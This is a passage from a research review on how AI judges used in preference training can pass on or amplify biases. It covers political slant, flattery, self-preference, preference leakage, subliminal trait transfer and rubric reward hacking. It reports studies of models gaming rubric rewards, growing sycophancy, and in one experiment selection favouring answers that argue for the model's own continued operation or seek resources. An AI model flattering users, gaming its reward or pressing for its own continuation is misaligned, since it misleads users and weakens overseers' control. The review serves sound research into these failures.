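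Tests of finished assistants can't show which stage of training caused the slant. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen base models on example answers and then on preferences. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came from the example answers. One set, WildChat, consists of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on a different set.

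Preference training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, usually changed the model's answers less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the winning and losing answers in such datasets take nearly the same positions, so the model can learn little political content from the labels. But on climate change, the share of supportive answers rose by 27 points with one algorithm and by only 1 point with DPO.

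Pretraining may already have set the direction of the bias. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that documents about policy leaned the same way in every pretraining and post-training dataset it examined. At each stage, the correlation between the model's stances and those of its training documents was at least 0.91.

### Answers and verdicts

A model that gives neutral answers can still be biased when it judges. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 before and after alignment training and argues that this training left the model's partisan structure intact beneath its neutral answers. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a similar pattern with race. Models described African Americans in positive terms when researchers asked directly, but when dialect was the only cue, the same models were more likely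 to assign speakers of African American English to low-status jobs. A judge that picks between two answers is also making a decision rather than stating an opinion, so a test of its stated opinions may miss its bias.

The evidence about political verdicts is less direct. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's classifications of the political bias of news sources had a slight left-leaning skew compared with people's. That doesn't show that GPT-4 would prefer the more left-leaning of two answers.

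The evidence on flattery is clearer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to agree more effusively with the user while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each pair, and the majority preferred the flattering version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Training on human labels for pairs like these would leave the amount of flattery roughly unchanged, while training on labels from any of these models would increase it.

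### Favouritism and shared mistakes

Many studies report that judges also favour their own text, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38 to +90 percent on one benchmark, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Researchers can allow for this by using questions with known answers or, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does, by comparing the judge's scores with independent "gold" judgements. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that guessing can also look like self-preference. A judge that answered a question badly is probably also unreliable at picking the better answer, and may choose its own by chance.

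To separate guesswork from favouritism, they collected cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer, also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge to choose again. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the worse answer when it was their own and when it was another model's.

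| Judge | Task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Following instructions | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Following instructions | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Academic knowledge | 19% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Academic knowledge | 65% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47% | 70% |

The smallest judge did no better than chance. GPT-4 and the small Llama model favored wrong answers less often when the answers were their own. The large Llama model did the opposite, preferring its own wrong answers to right ones 65 percent of the time and other models' wrong answers only 42 percent of the time. Repeatedly training on its labels would therefore make its own errors increasingly common and slowly remove those of other models. But this result rests on just 58 questions.

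A judge's favouritism towards a particular model matters less in RLAIF than in comparisons between models, because the same policy usually writes both answers. But the judge can still prefer the answer that is more typical of that policy. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. Such a preference would push the policy towards its most typical answers, much like the confidence reward that Fu and colleagues analysed.

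Telling a judge who wrote an answer can itself create bias. In one experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. In another, judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving such labels out.

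### Ten rounds of self-correction

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model repeatedly revises its work using its own scores. Six models translated sentences from Yoruba and three other languages into English. In each of up to ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it. A new version replaced the old one only if the model gave it a higher score. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25.

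A graduate student also scored 50 of the Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after the rewriting. GPT-4's own scores were too high by 8.1 points on average at the start and by 14.6 points after ten rounds. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations had not measurably improved.

In one case, GPT-4 and the student both gave the first translation −11. After two rewrites, "four rats without diabetes" had become "four non-diabetic rats", and GPT-4 scored the translation as perfect. The student still gave it −11, because the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic.

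The bias seems to compound, but the experiment involved no training. Part of the rise may also come from accepting new versions only when they score higher, which favors versions whose scores were high by chance. GPT-4 didn't score other models' translations, so we can't tell from the student's scores whether it was lenient only towards itself. Xu and colleagues found that accurate feedback from outside the model greatly reduced the bias, as did using a larger model.

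### Judges related to the policy

A judge can also favour a policy that learned from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained one copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged which copy did better.

Their leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If each student won 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other, the score would be 20 percent. The researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

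| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same developer and series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same developer but a different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The score hardly fell with the extra generation, so the second model inherited almost all of the effect.

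When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, though, since a small classifier could tell with 82 percent accuracy which of three teachers a student had learned from. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between a GPT and a Gemini judge fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

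Training on a model's labels produced much less leakage than training on its answers. In a version of the experiment closer to RLAIF, the students first learned from human-written answers and then trained with DPO on labels from GPT-4o or Gemini. After this single round of DPO, the leakage score was 5.2 percent.

### From labels to the reward model

A reward model can pick up a preference too slight to notice in individual labels. In a hypothetical example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, stress affects a human rater in one out of five comparisons and makes a certain kind of answer 15 percentage points more likely to win them. Over the whole dataset, that kind of answer's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the labels exactly then gives it a lasting advantage of about 0.12, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of long answers. With a weak KL penalty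 of $\tau = 0.1$, this advantage would raise the share of such answers from 50 to 77 percent. An AI judge's bias would have the same effect. Random errors wouldn't hide the shift from 0.50 to 0.53 in a large dataset. With about 1,100 labels, it is already twice the sampling error, and Constitutional AI used far more labels.

Reward models also rely on surface features more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, use of lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with the reward models'. The models may have learned this from the training data, in which answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4 percent of the time, and answers with lists beat answers without them 65.5 percent of the time.

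Part of this contrast comes from counting which answer scores higher and ignoring by how much. A reward model that perfectly learned the 54.4 percent preference for jargon would score the answer with jargon only 0.18 higher, but that would be enough to rank it first in every pair that was otherwise equal. Counting can't explain why these features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences in the test pairs but positively with the reward models' scores.

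Developers can partly correct a bias they know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their scores on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same.

Some of a reward model's preferences come from pretraining rather than from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied the scores that ten reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, gave to one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that one model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained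 both on the same preference data.

Across the ten models, those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, while those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. The difference was already present in the pretrained models, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. A policy and a reward model built from the same pretrained model can therefore share a bias even when an unrelated judge supplied every label.

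### Traits that the data never mention

A model can also pass a trait to a related model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that when a model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists could acquire the same favourite. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that interpret images. A model with a visual preference produced numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a second model, which started from the same original model and was trained on those labels, acquired part of the preference.

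A preference label carries much less information than a list of numbers. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Magistrali and colleagues used one copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the student and another as the judge. The student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The researchers measured the probability the judge assigned to each list, first with an ordinary instruction and then with one telling the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas. The list whose probability rose most with the second instruction became the winner, and the one whose probability rose least became the loser.

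They trained one copy of the student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both to choose a favourite from five animals. After DPO, the first copy gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82 percent of the questions for cats, 96 percent for lions and 52 percent for pandas. They then ran a second round with the trained students and the same judge. The table shows the gap in preference between the two copies. The paper gives no unit for this gap.

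| Animal | Fine-tuning on one list per pair, round 1 | Round 2 | DPO, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The claim in the paper's abstract that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds is true of ordinary fine-tuning, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three animals.

The labelling method also made transfer unusually easy, because subtracting the list's ordinary probability removes nearly everything except the effect of the animal. When the judge instead read two lists and named the one it preferred, as judges usually do, the transfer disappeared. The copy trained on normal labels then came out ahead on only 0, 12 and 34 percent of the questions for cats, lions and pandas. Successful transfer would have put it above 50 percent. Results were mixed when the judge had acquired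 its preference through training instead of an instruction.

Kim and Choi used the judge's score without subtracting anything from it and still found small effects. These effects arose partly through spelling. When the students wrote invented words, the judges favoured words that shared letters with the name of their animal.

Kim and Choi also made the judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the students still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, the students' preferences had clearly shifted in 6 of 12 settings, towards the judge's preference in 4 and away from it in 2. A judge's hidden preference can therefore affect a student's preferences without making them more like the judge's.

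This channel seems to need a very close match between judge and student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family, or from larger judges in 16 combinations, which included larger models from the student's own family. The larger judges still scored the lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists from the ones that would have influenced the student.

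### A judge from another developer

Changing the judge does less to reduce preferences for visible features such as length, flattery or a political position, because models from different developers often share them. The left-leaning models in the political tests came from several companies, and the three judges that preferred flattery came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Grading against rubrics doesn't guarantee independence either. *Who Judges Matters* cites studies which found that judges favoured models that behave like themselves, and that judges favoured models from their own family even when they used rubrics.

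*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three preferred longer answers and one, Skywork, did not. A developer worried about length could choose Skywork, but would need to check its other preferences.

Agreement between judges is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues compared students of GPT-4o with students of Llama 3.3, the leakage scores were close to zero, at −0.1 percent for Mistral and 1.7 percent for Qwen. Perhaps neither judge favoured its own student, or perhaps both favoured the same features. The score measures only how far the judges disagree, so it can't detect a bias they share.

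Adding a neutral outside judge may also not be enough if the old judge stays in use. Suppose the policy's own model judges pairs in which only one answer opens with a compliment, and picks that answer 60 percent of the time. If the developer gets half of the labels from an outside judge with no preference, compliments still win 55 percent of the time, so they keep spreading at half the speed. To stop the spread, the outside judge would have to choose the answer without a compliment 60 percent of the time.

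Models can also become less independent because they train on one another's text. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models, each trained on a mixture of real data, its own output and the other model's output, with people selecting some of the synthetic examples. They prove that if real data make up a large enough share of both mixtures, the two models settle into a single stable state.

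The effect of selection on that state is harder to predict. In the single-model loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, selection always helps. With two models, selection also changes what the second model learns, and the second model's output then returns to the first model's training data. Zhang and colleagues show that this feedback can strengthen the benefit, weaken it or turn it into a loss.

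Their theory is about selection by humans, not by AI judges. But it suggests why a developer can't assume that an outside judge will stay independent, since the judge's next version may learn from web text that the policy wrote. If the policy's own model and the outside judge both prefer flattering answers, switching judges will not remove the flattery.

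## Can an unbiased judge still amplify a bias?

A judge can amplify a bias it doesn't have. A preference label records which answer the judge preferred, but not why. If a policy's better answers also tend to have some unrelated trait, training rewards the trait along with the quality.

### How quality carries a trait along

Suppose half of a policy's answers contain a proverb, and 70 percent of those answers are good, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The judge ignores proverbs. It always picks a good answer over a bad one, and picks at random when both are good or both are bad. Answers with a proverb then beat answers without one 70 percent of the time, only because more of them are good. Under the earlier formula for compliments, their share rises to 60 percent after one round, 70 percent after two and 78 percent after three.

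This assumes that answers with a proverb keep the same advantage in every round, which they may not. If each new model copies the winners exactly, nearly all its answers soon become good, with or without a proverb, and the judge no longer has a reason to favor either kind. The share of answers with a proverb then levels off at 70 percent, because 70 percent of the good answers had one at the start.

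| Round | Advantage stays the same | Advantage fades as answers improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% |

A reward model can preserve the advantage. Proverbs are much easier to detect than good advice, so a reward model fitted to labels in which answers with proverbs usually win may reward the proverb itself. It will then score an answer with a proverb above an equally good answer without one, which the judge never did.

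Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact condition for growth. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used earlier, optimising a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ changes the trait's share by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

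The covariance is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average value of $e^{r/\tau}$ than answers without it. The reason for the higher average doesn't enter the formula, so the trait becomes more common whether it causes high scores or merely accompanies them.

The exponential also gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that half of the answers have a trait, and that one in ten of these scores 3 while the others score 0. All the answers without the trait score 0.5. Answers with the trait have a lower average score, 0.3 against 0.5, so a developer who compared only averages would expect the trait's share to fall. It does fall slightly, to 49.6 percent, with a strong penalty of $\tau = 10$, but it rises to 64 percent with $\tau = 1$ and to 94 percent with $\tau = 0.5$.

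### A word that the judge disliked

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested the mechanism with the word "AI". They prepared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its better answers were more likely to contain the word. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. The word appeared only in the preferred answer in 41 percent of the pairs and only in the rejected answer in 0.1 percent.

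Before training on these labels, the model used the word in 19 percent of its answers. After training, it used the word in nearly all of them, whether the researchers trained it with a reward model or with DPO.

A reward model can favour a word even when the judge that ranked its training data tends to choose answers without it. Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, only one of which contained the word "AI", and it chose the answer without the word 79.4 percent of the time. Yet the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 76.9 percent of such pairs.

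Human labels would have had the same problem. Twenty people picked the best and worst of four answers to each prompt, with usable results for 993 prompts. The word appeared only in the best answer in 36 percent of these cases, and only in the worst in 1.3 percent.

The researchers also tried four public reward models that had never seen these labels. When the content was similar, all four usually scored answers without the word higher, in Skywork's case by an average of 4.5 points. But among the prepared model's own answers, Skywork scored those with the word about 31 points higher, because they were much better in other respects. When each reward model picked the best of several answers, the word became more common among the chosen answers as the number of candidates rose.

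The same kind of selection, using reward models trained on labels for each bias, increased nine other biases. Three were political or social (sexism, populism and militarism), and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. In the remaining three, the model argued for its own continued operation, asked for more information and resources, or tried to improve its own reasoning. Hahm and colleagues selected among answers in these tests without training the policy further, so the results show what training would reward but not how much it would increase the biases.

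The best evidence that the link with quality caused the growth comes from versions of the model in which that link was weaker. In one version, answers with the word were only slightly better, and picking the best of 16 answers raised the word's share from 11 to 33 percent. In another, answers were about equally good with or without the word, and the share did not rise.

The labels could also affect models that had no such link. Hahm and colleagues used the original preference pairs to train reward models for an ordinary Qwen model and an ordinary Llama model. After reinforcement learning, the word's share rose from 10 to 21 percent in the Qwen model and from 11 to 15 percent in the Llama model. A developer who reuses an old preference dataset could therefore pass on a trait from the model that wrote its answers, even if that model is no longer in use.

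### Five rounds of fresh labels

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, collecting new labels in every round reduced over-optimisation. Hahm and colleagues tried the same remedy. After each round, the best version of the trained model answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and restarted training from the original prepared model.

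The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. But the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the developer would have had less bias but worse answers.

The composition of the labels explains the slowdown.

| Which answer contained the word | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
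| Only the winner | 41.2% | 22.5% | 16.9% |
| Both | 3.1% | 49.7% | 64.5% |
| Neither | 55.6% | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| Only the loser | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

By the fifth round, most pairs contained the word in both answers, because the model that wrote the new answers used it almost everywhere. Such pairs neither train a reward model to favour the word nor correct an existing preference for it. The new labels therefore reduced the share of pairs that taught the false preference, but did not reverse it. When only one answer contained the word, that answer still won more than 99 percent of the time.

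To contradict it, a developer would need pairs in which a good answer without the word beats an equally good or worse answer with the word. The prepared model rarely produced such pairs. A developer can create them by rewriting answers to add or remove a single trait, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for flattery and jargon, but only for traits that someone has thought to test.

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, but these did not solve the problem either. Two limited the word to at most 59 and 67 percent of answers, but the policies trained with them beat the original in only 64 and 70 percent of comparisons. The policy trained with the third won over 90 percent of comparisons but used the word in nearly every answer.

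### How often quality and bias go together unplanned

One objection is that Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and the word into the model. They accept that whether such a link arises in ordinary training is an open question. Their link was also very strong. Even in the version they call weak, the answer with the word won 97 percent of the pairs in which only one answer had it, partly because they compared the best of four answers with the worst.

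Links in real preference data look much weaker. The advantages that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in human-labelled data would raise the share of lists from 50 percent to only 58 percent in one round, and the share of jargon from 50 to 52 percent. These advantages also don't show that quality was responsible, since people may simply have liked lists. Quality is a more likely explanation for jargon's advantage. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed little except the amount of jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. This would be expected if jargon had won in the training data because it tended to appear in better responses.

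The evidence on flattery is more direct. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user stated or implied a false belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, even though nobody had deliberately trained the reward models to favor agreement.

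The scores also predicted the effect of selection. Picking the best of more and more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and rarer on the others. The experiment can't show whether the reward models' scores depended on agreement itself or on something that came with it, such as a confident tone. The direction of growth is the same either way, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to change the judge or the answers.

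Two traits that seem unrelated can also be linked unintentionally. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A judge that rewarded only concision would therefore tend to favour answers that sided with the poster.

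Politics may be another case. Hahm and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found political bias in reward models trained on data about truthfulness. If true statements in a dataset more often favour one political side, a reward model can learn to favour that side as well as true statements.

So unplanned links occur, but most of those measured so far are modest. Small links can still matter over many rounds if the advantage persists. A link that affects few pairs can matter too. When Hahm and colleagues mixed their biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5 percent share was enough to make the reward model favour the word about as strongly as before.

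### Putting the reasons into the reward

If the problem is that labels omit the judge's reasons, a developer can ask the judge to state them. Written principles only partly solve this problem. In Constitutional AI, the judge read a principle before choosing, but the reward model received only the choice and still had to infer the reason for it.

A rubric keeps the reasons apart. The judge scores an answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum:

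$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x, y)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A developer can read the weights and change them.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (September 2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues built a reward of this kind. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in the experiments. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored a set of answers on these criteria, and also ranked the answers after reading the whole constitution. The researchers then found the weights on the criteria that best reproduced each model's rankings.

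The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. The calculation controlled for the other 88 criteria, so Gemma's result is unlikely to be explained by a link between flattery and some quality that those criteria measured well. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

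Praise is sometimes deserved, so counting praise would confuse flattery with honest approval. To tell them apart, Gaebler and colleagues had the grader remove the user's opinion from the prompt and get a fresh answer from the same model. The original answer counted as sycophantic if its verdict was closer to what the user wanted to hear than the fresh answer's verdict was.

They then added a penalty for sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. To test the models, they asked each one to rate a text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap narrowed even for argumentative essays, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly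 because the grader's scores were imprecise.

A rubric can also keep out a bias in the labels if none of its criteria can express that bias. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to increasingly favour stereotypical jobs for men and women. Policies trained with ordinary reward models then gave more stereotypical advice and recommended more stereotypical films, while policies trained with the rubric hardly changed. One criterion measured whether a person's gender affected the advice, but none recorded which gender a job was associated with, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype.

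### Where a rubric cannot help

A rubric with no criterion about the word "AI" could not reward it directly. But if the answers containing it were also more accurate and helpful, they would meet more criteria and still win, as they did with the four outside reward models. Stopping this requires a penalty on the word, which a developer can write only if someone has noticed the trait.

A penalty on one trait can also push the policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, and its average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. The same training without the penalty changed neither. One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well.

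The criteria themselves can favour an unwanted trait. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. Even with a strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Many criteria rewarded the inclusion of a particular point, so a model could satisfy more of them by making more claims. None of the criteria in their data had a negative weight, so there was little penalty for the extra claims.

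*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a further loophole that comes from adding up criteria. An answer can make up for missing a crucial criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of ten minor details. An answer with all ten details but no advice to seek emergency care scores 10 out of 15, while one with that advice and four details scores 9.

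The grader's own biases also remain a problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*) planted known biases in a grader and could reliably reproduce policies that exploited them. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that a training grader newly marked as met and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

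Testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers would miss many of these failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always tell whether a bias has been removed or has moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring what it then writes, including its length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of this information to show that it had worked. Gaebler and colleagues did measure their trained models, but those models learned from answers chosen from a fixed pool, so the results don't show whether a policy that kept generating new answers, optimised for a higher score, would get around the rubric.

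## Do fresh weights and outside data stop the growth?

A developer who can't find every flaw in a judge can still change the training loop. They can start each generation from the original model's weights instead of the previous generation's, or mix in *reference data*, which is data from outside the loop, such as human writing or labels. Each change can stop a bias from growing in some loops but not in others.

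### When the newest answers always win

In Roe and colleagues' copying experiments, planted traits mostly stayed the same or weakened, but training on preferences gave a different result. The researchers planted a trait in a small Qwen model by running DPO on 100 pairs of answers. They trained each later generation on 40 to 160 new pairs, always with an answer from the previous generation as the winner and one from the original model as the loser. They set this preference themselves, without a judge comparing the answers, to imitate users who like each new version better than the old one.

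When each generation started from its predecessor's weights, faith in luck grew in every run with at least 80 pairs. Mystical bliss also grew strongly, cynicism about human nature grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The first models scored about the same for luck as the original, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the growth. Most answers stayed coherent, although in one typical run the sentences had become very short by the fourth generation. Coherence broke down in three runs, all of which had many pairs and a weak penalty for moving away from the previous model. The models' choice of words became more varied at first, whereas collapse would have made it less varied.

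When each generation restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The researchers tried to force growth with a higher learning rate and up to 600 pairs per generation. This raised the luck score slightly, but the score stopped rising after the second generation.

### Why restarting made the difference

The labels in this experiment record how the previous generation differs from the original model. Let $a_t$ be the logarithm of the factor by which generation $t$ has multiplied the original odds of some habit. Training on the labels pushes the next model in the direction of that difference. If one round of training adds $s$ times the difference, then

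$$a_t = (1+s)\,a_{t-1} \quad \text{(continual)}, \qquad a_t = s\,a_{t-1} \quad \text{(restarted)}$$

A continual model keeps the whole difference and adds to it, while a restarted model has only what it picked up in the latest round of training. Suppose the original model shows a habit in 10 percent of its answers, the planted model shows it in 20 percent, and $s$ is 0.5.

| Generation | Continual | Restarted |
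|---|---|---|
| Planted model | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 41% | 12% |
| 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 4 | 87% | 10% |

Restarting protects the model only if $s$ is below 1. In the exact solution for DPO, $s$ equals $1/\beta$, and Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4. If training had reached that solution, $s$ would have been at least 2.5, and the habit would have grown even with restarts. But they made only one pass through a few dozen to a few hundred pairs, which moves a model only part of the way there. So the protection probably came from combining restarts with light training. The formula doesn't explain why the growth under heavier training stopped so soon.

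The same arithmetic applies if the developer restarts the policy but uses each generation's model as the judge for the next. $s$ then depends on how strongly a model with the habit rewards it. If the judge is frozen, each restarted policy just inherits the judge's bias, as in the earlier example of long answers.

### Growth without preference labels

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of loop with supervised training. The team, which is not the one that studied political slant in GPT-2, fine-tuned models to continue American news articles. Each generation learned from 5,000 continuations that the previous one had written for new openings by human journalists. According to the paper's tables, 60 percent of the first training set came from right-leaning outlets, though the main text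 gives the opposite split. The researchers raised the right-leaning share to 78 percent over three generations to imitate a service whose left-leaning users gradually leave. In a control condition, they made the same change but trained on the journalists' own continuations.

A classifier then labelled the model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that were labelled right-leaning.

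| Generation | Human text, continual | Model text, continual | Human text, restarted | Model text, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Under continual training, the model trained on model-written text ended 12 points above its control. With restarts, the difference was 4 points, and the score barely changed in the last generation. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the 4-point difference is much less certain.

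The changing mix of openings can't be the main cause, because the controls had the same mix. Growth didn't require a changing mix either. When the researchers held the right-leaning share at 60 percent with the older Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.75 in three generations of continual training.

Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that under continual training the bias comes both from a model that is already more biased and from the skewed text it produces. Declining quality may also contribute. In the continual run, the model's fluency score fell from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3 on model-written text but held steady on human text. A model that follows an article less closely may fall back on the style most common in its training, which here was right-leaning. The next model then learns from left-leaning openings with right-leaning continuations, a mistake that journalists' continuations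 would have corrected in every round.

The test may also exaggerate the growth. The researchers sampled the training text in proportion to the model's probabilities, but tested the model with a deterministic method that gives one fixed continuation per article. A small change in probability can therefore reverse the slant of a whole continuation. In Roe and colleagues' document experiment, continual training produced no growth.

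Another task compared easy mathematics problems from Chinese school exams with hard ones from international olympiads. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank as the models trained on their own solutions, but only because overall accuracy fell, and fell further on the easy problems, where it had started higher. The gender gap for attorneys in the biography experiment vanished for a similar reason.

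The researchers also tried DPO on the news task, labelling pairs only by the quality of the writing. After three generations, the right-leaning share had gone from 0.63 to 0.61 with continual training and to 0.62 with restarts, both changes within sampling error. Roe and colleagues' continual models had grown more extreme under the same algorithm, but their labels favoured the trait in every generation, while the writing-quality labels probably had little to do with politics. Continual training accumulates drift towards a trait only when something in the training favours that trait.

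### How reference data limit the drift

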